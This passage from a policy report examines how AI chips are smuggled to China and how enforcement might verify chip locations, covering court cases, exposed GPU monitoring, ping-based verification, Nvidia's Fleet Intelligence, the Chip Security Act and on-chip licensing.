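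### Following the paperwork

Kondi worked from Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. An analyst can do this work without access to a chip, but has to read Chinese contracts, recognize a restricted chip from a model number in a long equipment list, and match one country's customs entries with another's.

The method finds small quantities. The 50 shipments averaged about $270,000 each, enough for about a dozen chips at the price Hao Global agreed to pay. The true volume is almost certainly higher, because the government records covered only six months and Kondi counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. This kind of search would miss chips declared as "computer parts" on the customs form.

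National trade statistics can reveal some diversion that individual records miss, because one country's recorded exports should roughly match its partner's recorded imports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to an analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of the gap could have innocent explanations, since Malaysia might record a server as an export to Hong Kong while China records the same server by its origin, and many servers contain no AI chips. The gap is a good reason to examine the Malaysian route, but investigators would still have to find the shipments.

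It is unclear whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted chips to China. Bloomberg and The New York Times reported that it was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Kondi traced its ownership and concluded that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg compared the company's imports of at least 136,000 GPUs with Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites, which cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 might be in China, or in a warehouse waiting for a data center to open, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating.

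Bloomberg later traced a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips to a data center in Shanghai. According to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, a company had listed the rack as collateral for a loan of about $14 million, and the reporters typed the rack's serial number into a public warranty database. The database led them to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought the rack. The borrower says it was one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the chips. The reporters could not trace the rack further without Gigabyte's sales records. Journalists often reach this limit, partly because they lack access to records that a government might be able to get in a criminal investigation.

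### Dummy servers

The largest US prosecution so far concerns a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that brokers repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, including at least $510 million of servers in a few weeks of spring 2025. The servers' manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro, which is not a defendant, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

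According to the indictment, when the Commerce Department came to inspect the missing servers, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun helped set up thousands of nonworking ones in a warehouse, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025 and reports that Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 to three conspiracy counts and obstruction of justice. The other two defendants, a co-founder of Super Micro and a former sales manager who is a fugitive, have not been convicted.

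The Information had already reported this trick in December 2024, when its investigation found that smugglers were copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and attaching them to other machines before inspections. Gregory Allen had quoted the investigation in written testimony to a House committee in 2025.

Serial numbers on labels don't prove that a server is genuine. It would be much harder to fool an inspector who chose a few servers in the warehouse at random, switched them on and obtained signed identity reports from their chips. If nine in ten servers were dummies, the chance that three random picks would all be genuine would be about one in a thousand. The inspector would need a power supply, some technical training and the seller's list of chip identities.

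The size of the orders might have raised suspicion before any site visit. According to the indictment, the buyer couldn't store or use the quantities it was ordering. Epoch AI estimates the purchases at about 80,000 chips, and servers containing that many would need roughly 100 megawatts. A compliance officer could have asked which data center had that much power available.

Criminal investigators can also collect evidence of intent, which hardware tests can't provide. Fortune (2026) describes messages in court records from a separate case, in which a suspect allegedly told an associate in capital letters not to mention China and then asked for references to it to be deleted. Prosecutors need evidence like this because a chip's presence in China doesn't show which of its previous owners knew where it was going.

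### Finding chips through their monitoring software

Lava, an Israeli security firm, found chips remotely using data from DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that reads each GPU's temperature, power use, workload and errors. The tool publishes these readings, along with the exact chip model and a unique identifier, at a web address where the operator's other software can collect them. Operators are supposed to keep the address private, but many don't. In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers publicly exposing this information for more than 12,000 GPUs, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026).

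In October, Lava said that 32 B300 chips, which require a US license for export to China, had appeared at internet addresses there. The 32 were among 374 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation at Chinese addresses, about 86% of which were in groups of eight, the usual arrangement in an AI server, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Lava counted 4,724 Nvidia GPUs of all kinds at Chinese addresses. Help Net Security's earlier figure for China was 1,967, and it is unclear why the numbers differ.

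Lava warned that the addresses don't prove where the hardware is, and that the finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred." Press reports connected the addresses to the state-owned carrier China Telecom, which Lava's post did not name. China Telecom may only have provided the internet connection.

The readings are also unsigned, so someone could set up a web page that imitates a B300. The identifiers would be most useful to Nvidia or a server maker, which could look up the first buyer of each chip if its sales records include them. Nobody can estimate the total number of chips in China from this sample because it includes only operators who left their monitoring open. A careful smuggler would not be in it, and Lava has publicly advised other operators to restrict access to their monitoring.

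### Trackers in shipments

Investigators who already suspect a buyer can hide a tracker in the shipment. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had done this with some AI server shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, placing trackers in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. A typical tracker determines its position from satellite or mobile-phone signals and sends it back over a mobile network. If servers sold to a Malaysian data center turn up in Shenzhen, investigators know that they were diverted and by which route.

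The limits of trackers are mostly practical. Metal shipping containers and server cases can block their signals, and their batteries run down. A tracker in the packaging would be left behind if someone repacked the servers, as the brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly did. One hidden inside a server lasts longer but is harder to install without the buyer noticing. Reuters also found that resellers knew about the practice and looked for the devices. Trackers therefore suit criminal investigations of particular buyers better than routine monitoring of every export. Nvidia is working on a tool that would locate chips after installation without a hidden tracker.

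### Why renting defeats a location check

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 10,000 Blackwell chips, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a company in Beijing. The Beijing company could then train a model on the chips as if it owned them. Shipment tracking would show that the chips reached Malaysia, an inspector would find every serial number in place, and even a perfect location system would show that no chip had moved.

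Southeast Asian countries rose rapidly up the list of importers of advanced US chips as the US tightened controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). One installation in Malaysia, intended for the Chinese company ByteDance, had 36,000 Blackwell chips and would have cost more than $2.5 billion.

The law was unclear on remote access to chips. In 2023, BIS began to require a license for chips destined for companies with Chinese headquarters, wherever they operated. In May 2026, it reaffirmed that this covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (CM Trade Law, 2026). But BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that advice as widely cited. Many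 companies reasonably concluded that Chinese customers could rent access to chips they could not buy.

Evidence from finished AI models can't separate renting from smuggling either. In November 2026, the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs studied the published parameters of Chinese models. Training begins with random numbers, and the way chips generate them depends partly on how many processor cores each chip has. The researchers recovered traces of those starting numbers and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. This is strong evidence of which chips trained the models, but it doesn't show where the chips were, because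 a Blackwell chip leaves the same pattern in any country.

To find out who is renting chips, investigators need contracts, payment records, customer accounts and company ownership data. They also need to look beyond the first customer, since a Chinese company can rent or buy chips through an intermediary.

### The November 2026 rule

The BIS rule that tightened foundries' checks on chip designers also addresses the renting of computing power. A company now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

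If a data center starts serving such a customer on a significant scale after delivery, its owner or operator must get a license. Data centers that already had these customers and want to keep serving them must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt.

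BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS is considering penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and tighter licensing. The rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

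"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, at one data center or across linked ones. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that linked sites include those that share resources or balance workloads as a unified whole. A verifier therefore has to understand both who owns the sites and how their networks operate. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. That would be awkward for one large training run but much less so for inference, because each site can serve its own users.

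The recommender exemption creates a similar difficulty, because the same GPUs can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, and a customer contract can't be used to verify which they are doing.

Companies do most of the checking. Exporters must keep records of how the data center vets its customers, including who owns them, as National Law Review notes. If a data center refuses to provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. These requirements give honest suppliers a reason to ask questions they could previously avoid. They are much less effective against a customer with forged ownership papers, as Lenovo's experience suggests.

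The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over this kind of access, and WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited the rentals. If a court disagreed, the government could lose its main way to make foreign data centers identify their customers, and checking the chips' location would not reveal who those customers are.

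## Can a chip's location be verified after it is sold?

On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of GPU servers to China under paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). In a case like this, a chip's location would show that the paperwork was false, though not who was renting the chip. Once someone has repacked the boxes, shipping records can't provide that evidence, so it has to come from the chip itself or an in-person inspection.

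*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of the options by the think tank IAPS, found that the most promising was to time a signal to the chip and back. This method is called ping-based or delay-based location verification. A ping is a short message sent to a computer to get a reply.

### From a reply time to a distance

The verifier sets up a trusted computer, called a landmark server, at a known address, such as a data center in Singapore. To check a chip, the server sends it a fresh random number, as in attestation, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signed number back through its host computer. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature.

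The signature shows that the reply came from a specific chip, provided nobody else has the key. Without the signature, any computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

The time on the clock limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

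If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of the server. That area includes Singapore, the southern end of Malaysia and some Indonesian islands. A chip in Shenzhen could not have sent the reply, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore and a signal would take at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back.

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fiber, so a cautious verifier would use that figure instead. The radius of the circle for a 2-millisecond reply would then grow to 300 km, and the minimum reply time from Shenzhen would fall to about 17 milliseconds, which still leaves a wide margin.

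An owner can delay a chip's reply to make it seem farther away than it is, but no one can make it seem closer, because the signal would have to travel faster than light. Even someone who controls the building, the network and the host computer can't get a chip in Shenzhen to answer a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds.

Ordinary delays also make chips seem farther away. Cables rarely run straight, traffic queues at busy routers, and the chip needs time to sign. A verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but only if it were sure that nobody could sign faster. Suppose a chip in Singapore takes 12 milliseconds to answer. The response shows only that the chip is within 1,200 km of the server. That range covers much of Southeast Asia but no part of mainland China, so the check still works. At about 20 milliseconds, the range reaches Hainan, China's southernmost province, and the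 check can no longer rule out China.

Congestion slows replies, so it can make a nearby chip fail the check but cannot make a distant chip pass. Verifiers can reduce these false alarms by repeating the check and keeping the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to prove that the chip was nearby.

The circle has to be smaller near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there could receive a 2-millisecond reply from a chip in China, but not a 1-millisecond one. Using several servers narrows the location further, because the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap. A larger network would also put more of the world's data centers close to a server.

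Export enforcement needs only a chip's approximate location. In 2025 CNAS recommended that chip designers add software that an owner could use to prove a chip is not in China, and locating the chip to within a circle hundreds of kilometers wide is often enough to do that. The method has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, but years of use against smugglers would be a much harder test.

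### The alternatives

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, judged location methods by four criteria: verifiability (an outsider can confirm the result), accuracy (the result is precise enough to use), security (the method resists cheating) and repeatability (the verifier can check again later). The table shows how each method works and its main weakness.

| Method | What the verifier gets | Main difficulty |
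|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | A position calculated by a receiver beside the chip | Walls block the signals, and a cheat can imitate them |
| Network mapping | The networks through which the chip connects | Owners can route traffic through another country |
| Inventory software | A list of the chips in the owner's machines | The owner controls the machines |
| Video inspection | Pictures of the hardware | Pictures don't prove an address or what is inside a case |
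| Mail-in inspection | Selected chips, sent to an inspector | A chip in the mail is not where it normally runs |
| Physical inspection | Direct access to the hardware | Travel, staff time and permission to enter |
| Ping-based verification | A signed and timed reply | The chip must be on and connected, and its key must be secret |

According to CSET and Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, only physical inspection and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. None of the others resists cheating well enough, and some are also too imprecise or too hard for an outsider to confirm. In most of the rejected methods, the person under suspicion handles the evidence. A satellite receiver, for example, calculates and reports its own position, and the verifier has to trust the report. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives this as a reason to prefer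 timing, and adds that satellite signals often can't get through data center walls.

Network mapping is still useful for finding places to investigate. Lava, for example, used it to find B300 chips at Chinese internet addresses. But a smuggler could route traffic so that chips in China appear to be in Malaysia.

Inspectors who visit a site can check a random sample of its chips instead of every one. Suppose a tenth of a data center's chips are missing, and an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the seller's list and asks to see those chips. The chance that at least one of the 30 is missing is about 96%. If only 1% of the chips were missing, the inspector would need to ask for about 300 to have a similar chance. The sample can be small even for a very large site. The inspector also has to make sure that each chip is genuine, since smugglers have faked serial number labels.

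The visit also has to be a surprise. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating items before the auditors arrive, and that nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason. Even a perfect inspection shows only where the chips were that day, whereas a landmark server could repeat its check every hour.

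### Ten million scenarios

CSET's researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, ping-based checks were expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

CSET expects the advantage of ping-based checks over in-person inspections to grow as companies install more chips, because inspectors have to travel to each new site and return to it later. Landmark servers and their software cost money to set up, but checking one more chip adds little to that cost.

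Because the finding holds in every scenario, it doesn't depend on a single guess about something like the price of an inspection. But all the scenarios come from the same model, and running it millions of times can't correct for something it leaves out. The comparison is also per dollar, so it doesn't mean that ping-based checks would find most smuggled chips, or that a government could do without inspectors, whom CSET wants to follow up the leads.

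CSET is lukewarm about location verification overall. It thinks the measure is affordable, though not cheap, and would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. CSET says the added cost might make some smugglers give up, but nobody can know how many.

CSET would make one body responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be and reporting any that is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Chips change hands several times, so if each seller had to track only its own sales, there might be nobody responsible for a chip after its third sale. For the servers, CSET recommends an outside operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. The concern is reasonable, because a chip designer that ran the servers would be reporting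 its own customers to the government.

CSET proposes that BIS first let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, rather than require ping-based checks immediately. After a trial period, BIS could require the best methods. This seems sensible because the technology has been demonstrated but has not had a large public test against people trying to defeat it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

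Nvidia has built software that can partly verify a chip's location. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. It would use communication delays and the chip's security features, and customers could choose whether to install it.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, and Nvidia offers it free to owners and users of its data-center GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends the GPUs' temperatures, power use, errors and other data to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays the whole fleet on one screen. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

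Once a day, or on request, the service also collects signed reports from the chips to check that the chips are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. Fleet Intelligence offers this check only for the Blackwell and Rubin generations, though it can also monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. This gap is important because smugglers have handled many H100s and H200s. It appears to be a limit of the service and not of the hardware, given the successful demonstration on H100s.

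Nvidia's technical description of Fleet Intelligence covers inventory, health and integrity, but not how the service establishes a chip's location. So outsiders can't tell whether it counts as ping-based verification or as inventory software, which CSET considers insecure. The service's signed reports prove a chip's identity, but they would prove its location only if a trusted server also timed them.

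Nvidia began pressing customers to enroll in November 2026. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. For everyone else it was voluntary, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

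Nvidia went further on November 30, saying it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which would let them show BIS auditors which chips they had and where. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about chips reaching China, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports.

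Nvidia's announcement gave no starting date and didn't say how the company would check location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company also disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia could still impose a strong sanction by refusing to sell a customer more chips.

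Coverage is also small so far. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000, and Nvidia counts tens of millions of its chips in approved countries. If that means at least 20 million, the tool covers roughly half a percent of them. The companies that volunteered are probably also among the least likely to smuggle chips.

### The Chip Security Act

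Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In June 2026, Representative Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding a revised text to the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

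The June text would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips and servers sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted the product to a country under a US arms embargo or to another country that the department named. The requirement would cover data center products under export classifications 3A090 and 4A090 and the related ".z" codes.

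The department could accept any of several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for, if the department is satisfied that the company keeps continuous control of them
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
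- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Europe might only have to sign statements, while a little-known reseller in Southeast Asia would have to accept pings. The department could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information.

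The rules could require companies to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be. In a ping-based system, the usual sign of trouble is a missing or late reply, so without required reporting the system would produce little that investigators could use.

The amendment may not be construed as directing the department to require kill switches (which disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Satellite receivers would need such changes, so they are an unlikely choice, but a ping system could run on chips that already have signing keys.

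The requirements would also not apply to chips in the United States until someone exported them. A front company could buy chips from an American seller, as Hao Global allegedly did, and smuggle them abroad without adding the required mechanism.

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the department would owe Congress its recommendations by late July 2027, draft regulations by late September and a final rule by the end of the year. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that these periods are far too long given the pace of AI, although they are maximums. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030, because the department would have two years to complete its first review of them and up to two more to require any it judged appropriate.

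The March text that Rehman quotes would have required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires it to the extent consistent with the recommendations that the department itself sends to Congress. If the department recommended little more than occasional inventories, it could satisfy the law with those. The department could also waive the requirements. It would first have to find that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security interests. It would also have to find that its existing export control powers had not done enough about the problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the requirements, and give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

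By December 4, the Act had cleared most political obstacles. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach it to the final defense bill, and the last committee chairman whose approval it needed had approved it the day before. People familiar with the talks said the bill had changed very little. Congress still had to publish and pass the combined package, as it has done every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism, so companies may be able to comply by using the kind of software that CSET considers insecure.

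### Chips that don't answer

A chip without power or a network connection can't reply to a ping, so smugglers can hide a chip's location by keeping it disconnected from the landmark servers. Investigators would then learn, for example, that the chip last replied from Malaysia in March, but not that it is now in Shenzhen.

Supporters reply that when a chip stops responding, inspectors have a lead, because they can ask its last known owner to explain where it is or show it to them. This lead is less useful the more often chips stop responding for innocent reasons. Suppose companies had enrolled 2 million exported chips, and 1% of them, or 20,000, stopped responding in a given month because of repairs, moves or network faults. If another 5,000 had stopped responding because they were smuggled, four out of five alarms would be false.

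Investigators could still distinguish many smuggling cases from breakdowns, because smuggled chips tend to disappear together. A few hundred failures spread over a hundred data centers would look ordinary, but if 5,000 chips from one new customer stopped responding in the same week, that would justify a visit. A patient smuggler could spread out the losses, but would have to keep the remaining chips running in the meantime.

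Huang says that Nvidia has counted every one of Megaspeed's GPUs, but Bloomberg's comparison of imports with Nvidia's inventory left about 50,000 unaccounted for. If those chips had been running in approved data centers, a ping system could have confirmed it within hours. If they had been in a warehouse until a building was ready, they would not have responded, just as chips in China would not, and someone would have had to go and count them. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List of restricted companies on November 23, before the chips had been accounted for, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

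Chips smuggled before the system started would never have been enrolled in it. A new requirement could reduce the flow of chips to China, but it would not affect the hundreds of thousands that Epoch AI estimates are already there. Some military and research computers are also kept offline for security, so they would need inspections instead.

### Copied keys and new weaknesses

The distance calculation assumes that only the chip can sign the reply. If an attacker copied the chip's key, another machine near the landmark server could answer in its place and pass the check. This is worse than no reply, which would at least raise an alarm. The risk depends mostly on whether the attacker has to break each chip separately, which might cost more than the chips are worth, or can exploit one flaw across thousands of them. Surprise inspections give some protection in either case, because an inspector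 would find that the chip isn't there.

Critics also worry that tracking software gives hackers another way in. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava disclosed a flaw in October 2026 in DCGM Exporter, the Nvidia monitoring tool whose exposed readings Lava had used to find chips. The flaw let an outsider crash the monitoring without a password. Nvidia has fixed it. Fleet Intelligence draws on the same family of monitoring software, but that doesn't mean it had the same flaw.

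A ping system needs much less information than fleet monitoring does. It requires only the chip's identity and the time of its reply, not the customer's data or models. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites software experts who told Reuters that location checks are possible without compromising a chip's security. The register of locations may be a more attractive target than the chips themselves, since it would show a foreign intelligence service where most of the world's exported AI chips were and who was using them.

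The bill's supporters sometimes overstate its safeguards. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the June text says the Act doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or anything else that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban, especially because the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

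### Industry doubts and foreign buyers

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but a cosponsor of the bill says Nvidia privately told him that tracking is feasible. The claim of infeasibility is hard to maintain now that Nvidia is requiring customers to use a tool that it says can verify location. The objection that the requirements are untested is fairer, because no published trial has shown how often chips that are where they should be would fail a check across millions of machines, or how the system would perform against a determined opponent.

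*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) argued that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context, because a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The point about context is correct, and it is why the government also needs rules on renting. But location is still useful, because a chip that has left its approved country is a problem whoever is using it. Enforcement also doesn't need real-time tracking, since a monthly check would be enough to show that a shipment had disappeared.

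Lost trust abroad may be the hardest drawback to measure. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors, which Nvidia denies. But China can't legally buy the most advanced chips, so the trust of companies in places such as Malaysia, the Gulf states and Europe matters more. These companies may dislike having an American agency keep a record of their computers, and some may face local laws on where data can go. The June text directs the department to be flexible about such laws.

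Some buyers may accept the checks in return for easier access to chips. The bill asks the department to consider relaxing export rules for countries whose chips carry these mechanisms, which would give honest customers a reason to enroll. Open source code also helps, because a customer's own engineers can confirm what the software sends. The independent operator that CSET recommends would ease worries about Nvidia's conflict of interest. It would do less to reassure a customer worried mainly about the US government, because the operator would need BIS certification and would send BIS the results.

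## What can security built into the chip prove or prevent?

A timed location check is only as reliable as the secret key that signs the chip's reply. The same key could support stronger controls. With the right firmware, a chip could count how much computing it had done, stop when a license ran out, or connect to only a limited number of other chips. Recent AI chips already have some of the security features these controls would need. But Nvidia markets those features as protection for customers' data and doesn't claim they would withstand an attack by an owner with a well-equipped laboratory.

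### How a chip keeps a secret

Every message a chip signs depends on the chip's root of trust, a small piece of hardware that the rest of the chip relies on but can't check. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia's root of trust verifies both the GPU's identity and its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The identity comes from the secret key, which the factory writes into the chip by blowing fuses, microscopic links in the silicon. Blowing a fuse changes it permanently, so software can't replace the key later.

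Anyone can generate a key pair, so a signature proves little unless someone vouches for the key that made it. Nvidia vouches for keys with a hierarchy of certificates. For its network switches, a central authority certifies a second authority, which certifies signing systems at the factories, and those certify each device, according to Nvidia's attestation documentation. A verifier who trusts the central authority can check every link. But someone who took over a factory's signing system could issue valid certificates for devices that don't exist, so the factory's signing key needs protection before the chip is sold.

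Each time the chip starts, secure boot checks that Nvidia has signed the firmware before running it. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next restart. On the H100 this happens in stages, with trust passing through three small processors, according to an answer on Nvidia's developer forum to the question *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* An attacker who broke into an early stage could interfere with the later ones.

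A valid signature shows who released the firmware but not whether it has flaws. Old versions have valid signatures too, so an attacker could try to reinstall one with a known weakness. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. If version 5 has a flaw that Nvidia fixes in version 6, the chip will no longer start with version 5 once the owner raises the counter to 6.

### Protected execution

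A protected execution environment hides programs and data from the rest of the machine while the chip works on them. Nvidia sells this feature as confidential computing. It prevents a cloud provider's staff from reading a model that a company runs on a rented server.

A suitable Intel or AMD CPU first creates an isolated virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The GPU and its driver software set up a temporary key and encrypt the data they exchange. The customer then obtains signed evidence from both the GPU and the CPU, and releases the key that unlocks the model only if the evidence matches the reference values. The GPU also blocks several routes that technicians normally use to manage or debug a server, because those routes could expose the customer's data.

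This would make a signed report about software much more useful to a verifier, since nobody could secretly change the program afterward. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses one application, in which two parties could agree on a test program and run it on a secret model without either seeing the other's material.

Each generation of NVIDIA chips protects more of the system. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes extending this protection to all 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack. A training run on tens of thousands of chips would still need protection between racks.

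Encryption slows chips only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In the company's tests of a large language model on B300 chips, throughput fell by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the workload. Those tests covered inference, so they don't show how much encryption would slow training.

### Licenses that run out

Refusing to let a company buy more chips doesn't affect the chips it already has. Offline licensing would give a government some control over those too, because each chip would stop working unless its owner kept obtaining permission to use it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal design that chip makers could deliver as a firmware update.

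The license is a small file signed by the regulator. It lists one chip, a license number, and an allowed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the license is for that chip, and that the license number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the new number and runs normally while a meter counts down the allowed cycles. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another license.

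Petrie's example license allows a quadrillion cycles, which would last about six days at 2 billion cycles a second. The owner could request licenses by email and load them by hand, so the system would also work for research computers that a landmark server can't reach because they have no internet connection.

Much of the design deals with cheating. Someone might restore the chip's memory to an earlier state and reuse a license. Petrie prefers to prevent this by recording used licenses in fuses, which nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each license used up one of 100 fuses, a chip with a five-year life would need licenses lasting at least 18 days. Longer licenses are less trouble for honest owners but give smugglers more time before a chip stops. An owner could also stockpile licenses, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue more only after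 receiving signed proof that the chip has used the old ones.

Existing chips may be able to support this. Petrie infers that Nvidia's H100 has the essential features because its product brief describes firmware verification and rollback protection, although the amount of spare secure memory is unknown. Without access to Nvidia's internal designs, Petrie roughly estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, with deployment possible within a year. A version with better protection in the hardware would take two to four years by the same estimate.

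Chips already sold are a bigger problem because their owners would have to install the new firmware. Petrie suggests making warranties or easier access to future chips depend on installing it. That might persuade a cloud company in Malaysia, but not someone in Shenzhen with smuggled H100s, who has no warranty to lose and can keep using the old firmware. Licensing would therefore work best for chips that left the factory with the new firmware installed and the rollback counter already raised.

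### Meters and kill switches

The meter in Petrie's design could be useful even if it couldn't stop a chip. A verifier could check the work the operator declared against the number of cycles the data center's chips had run. If supposedly idle chips had run at full speed for a month, the operator would have to explain why.

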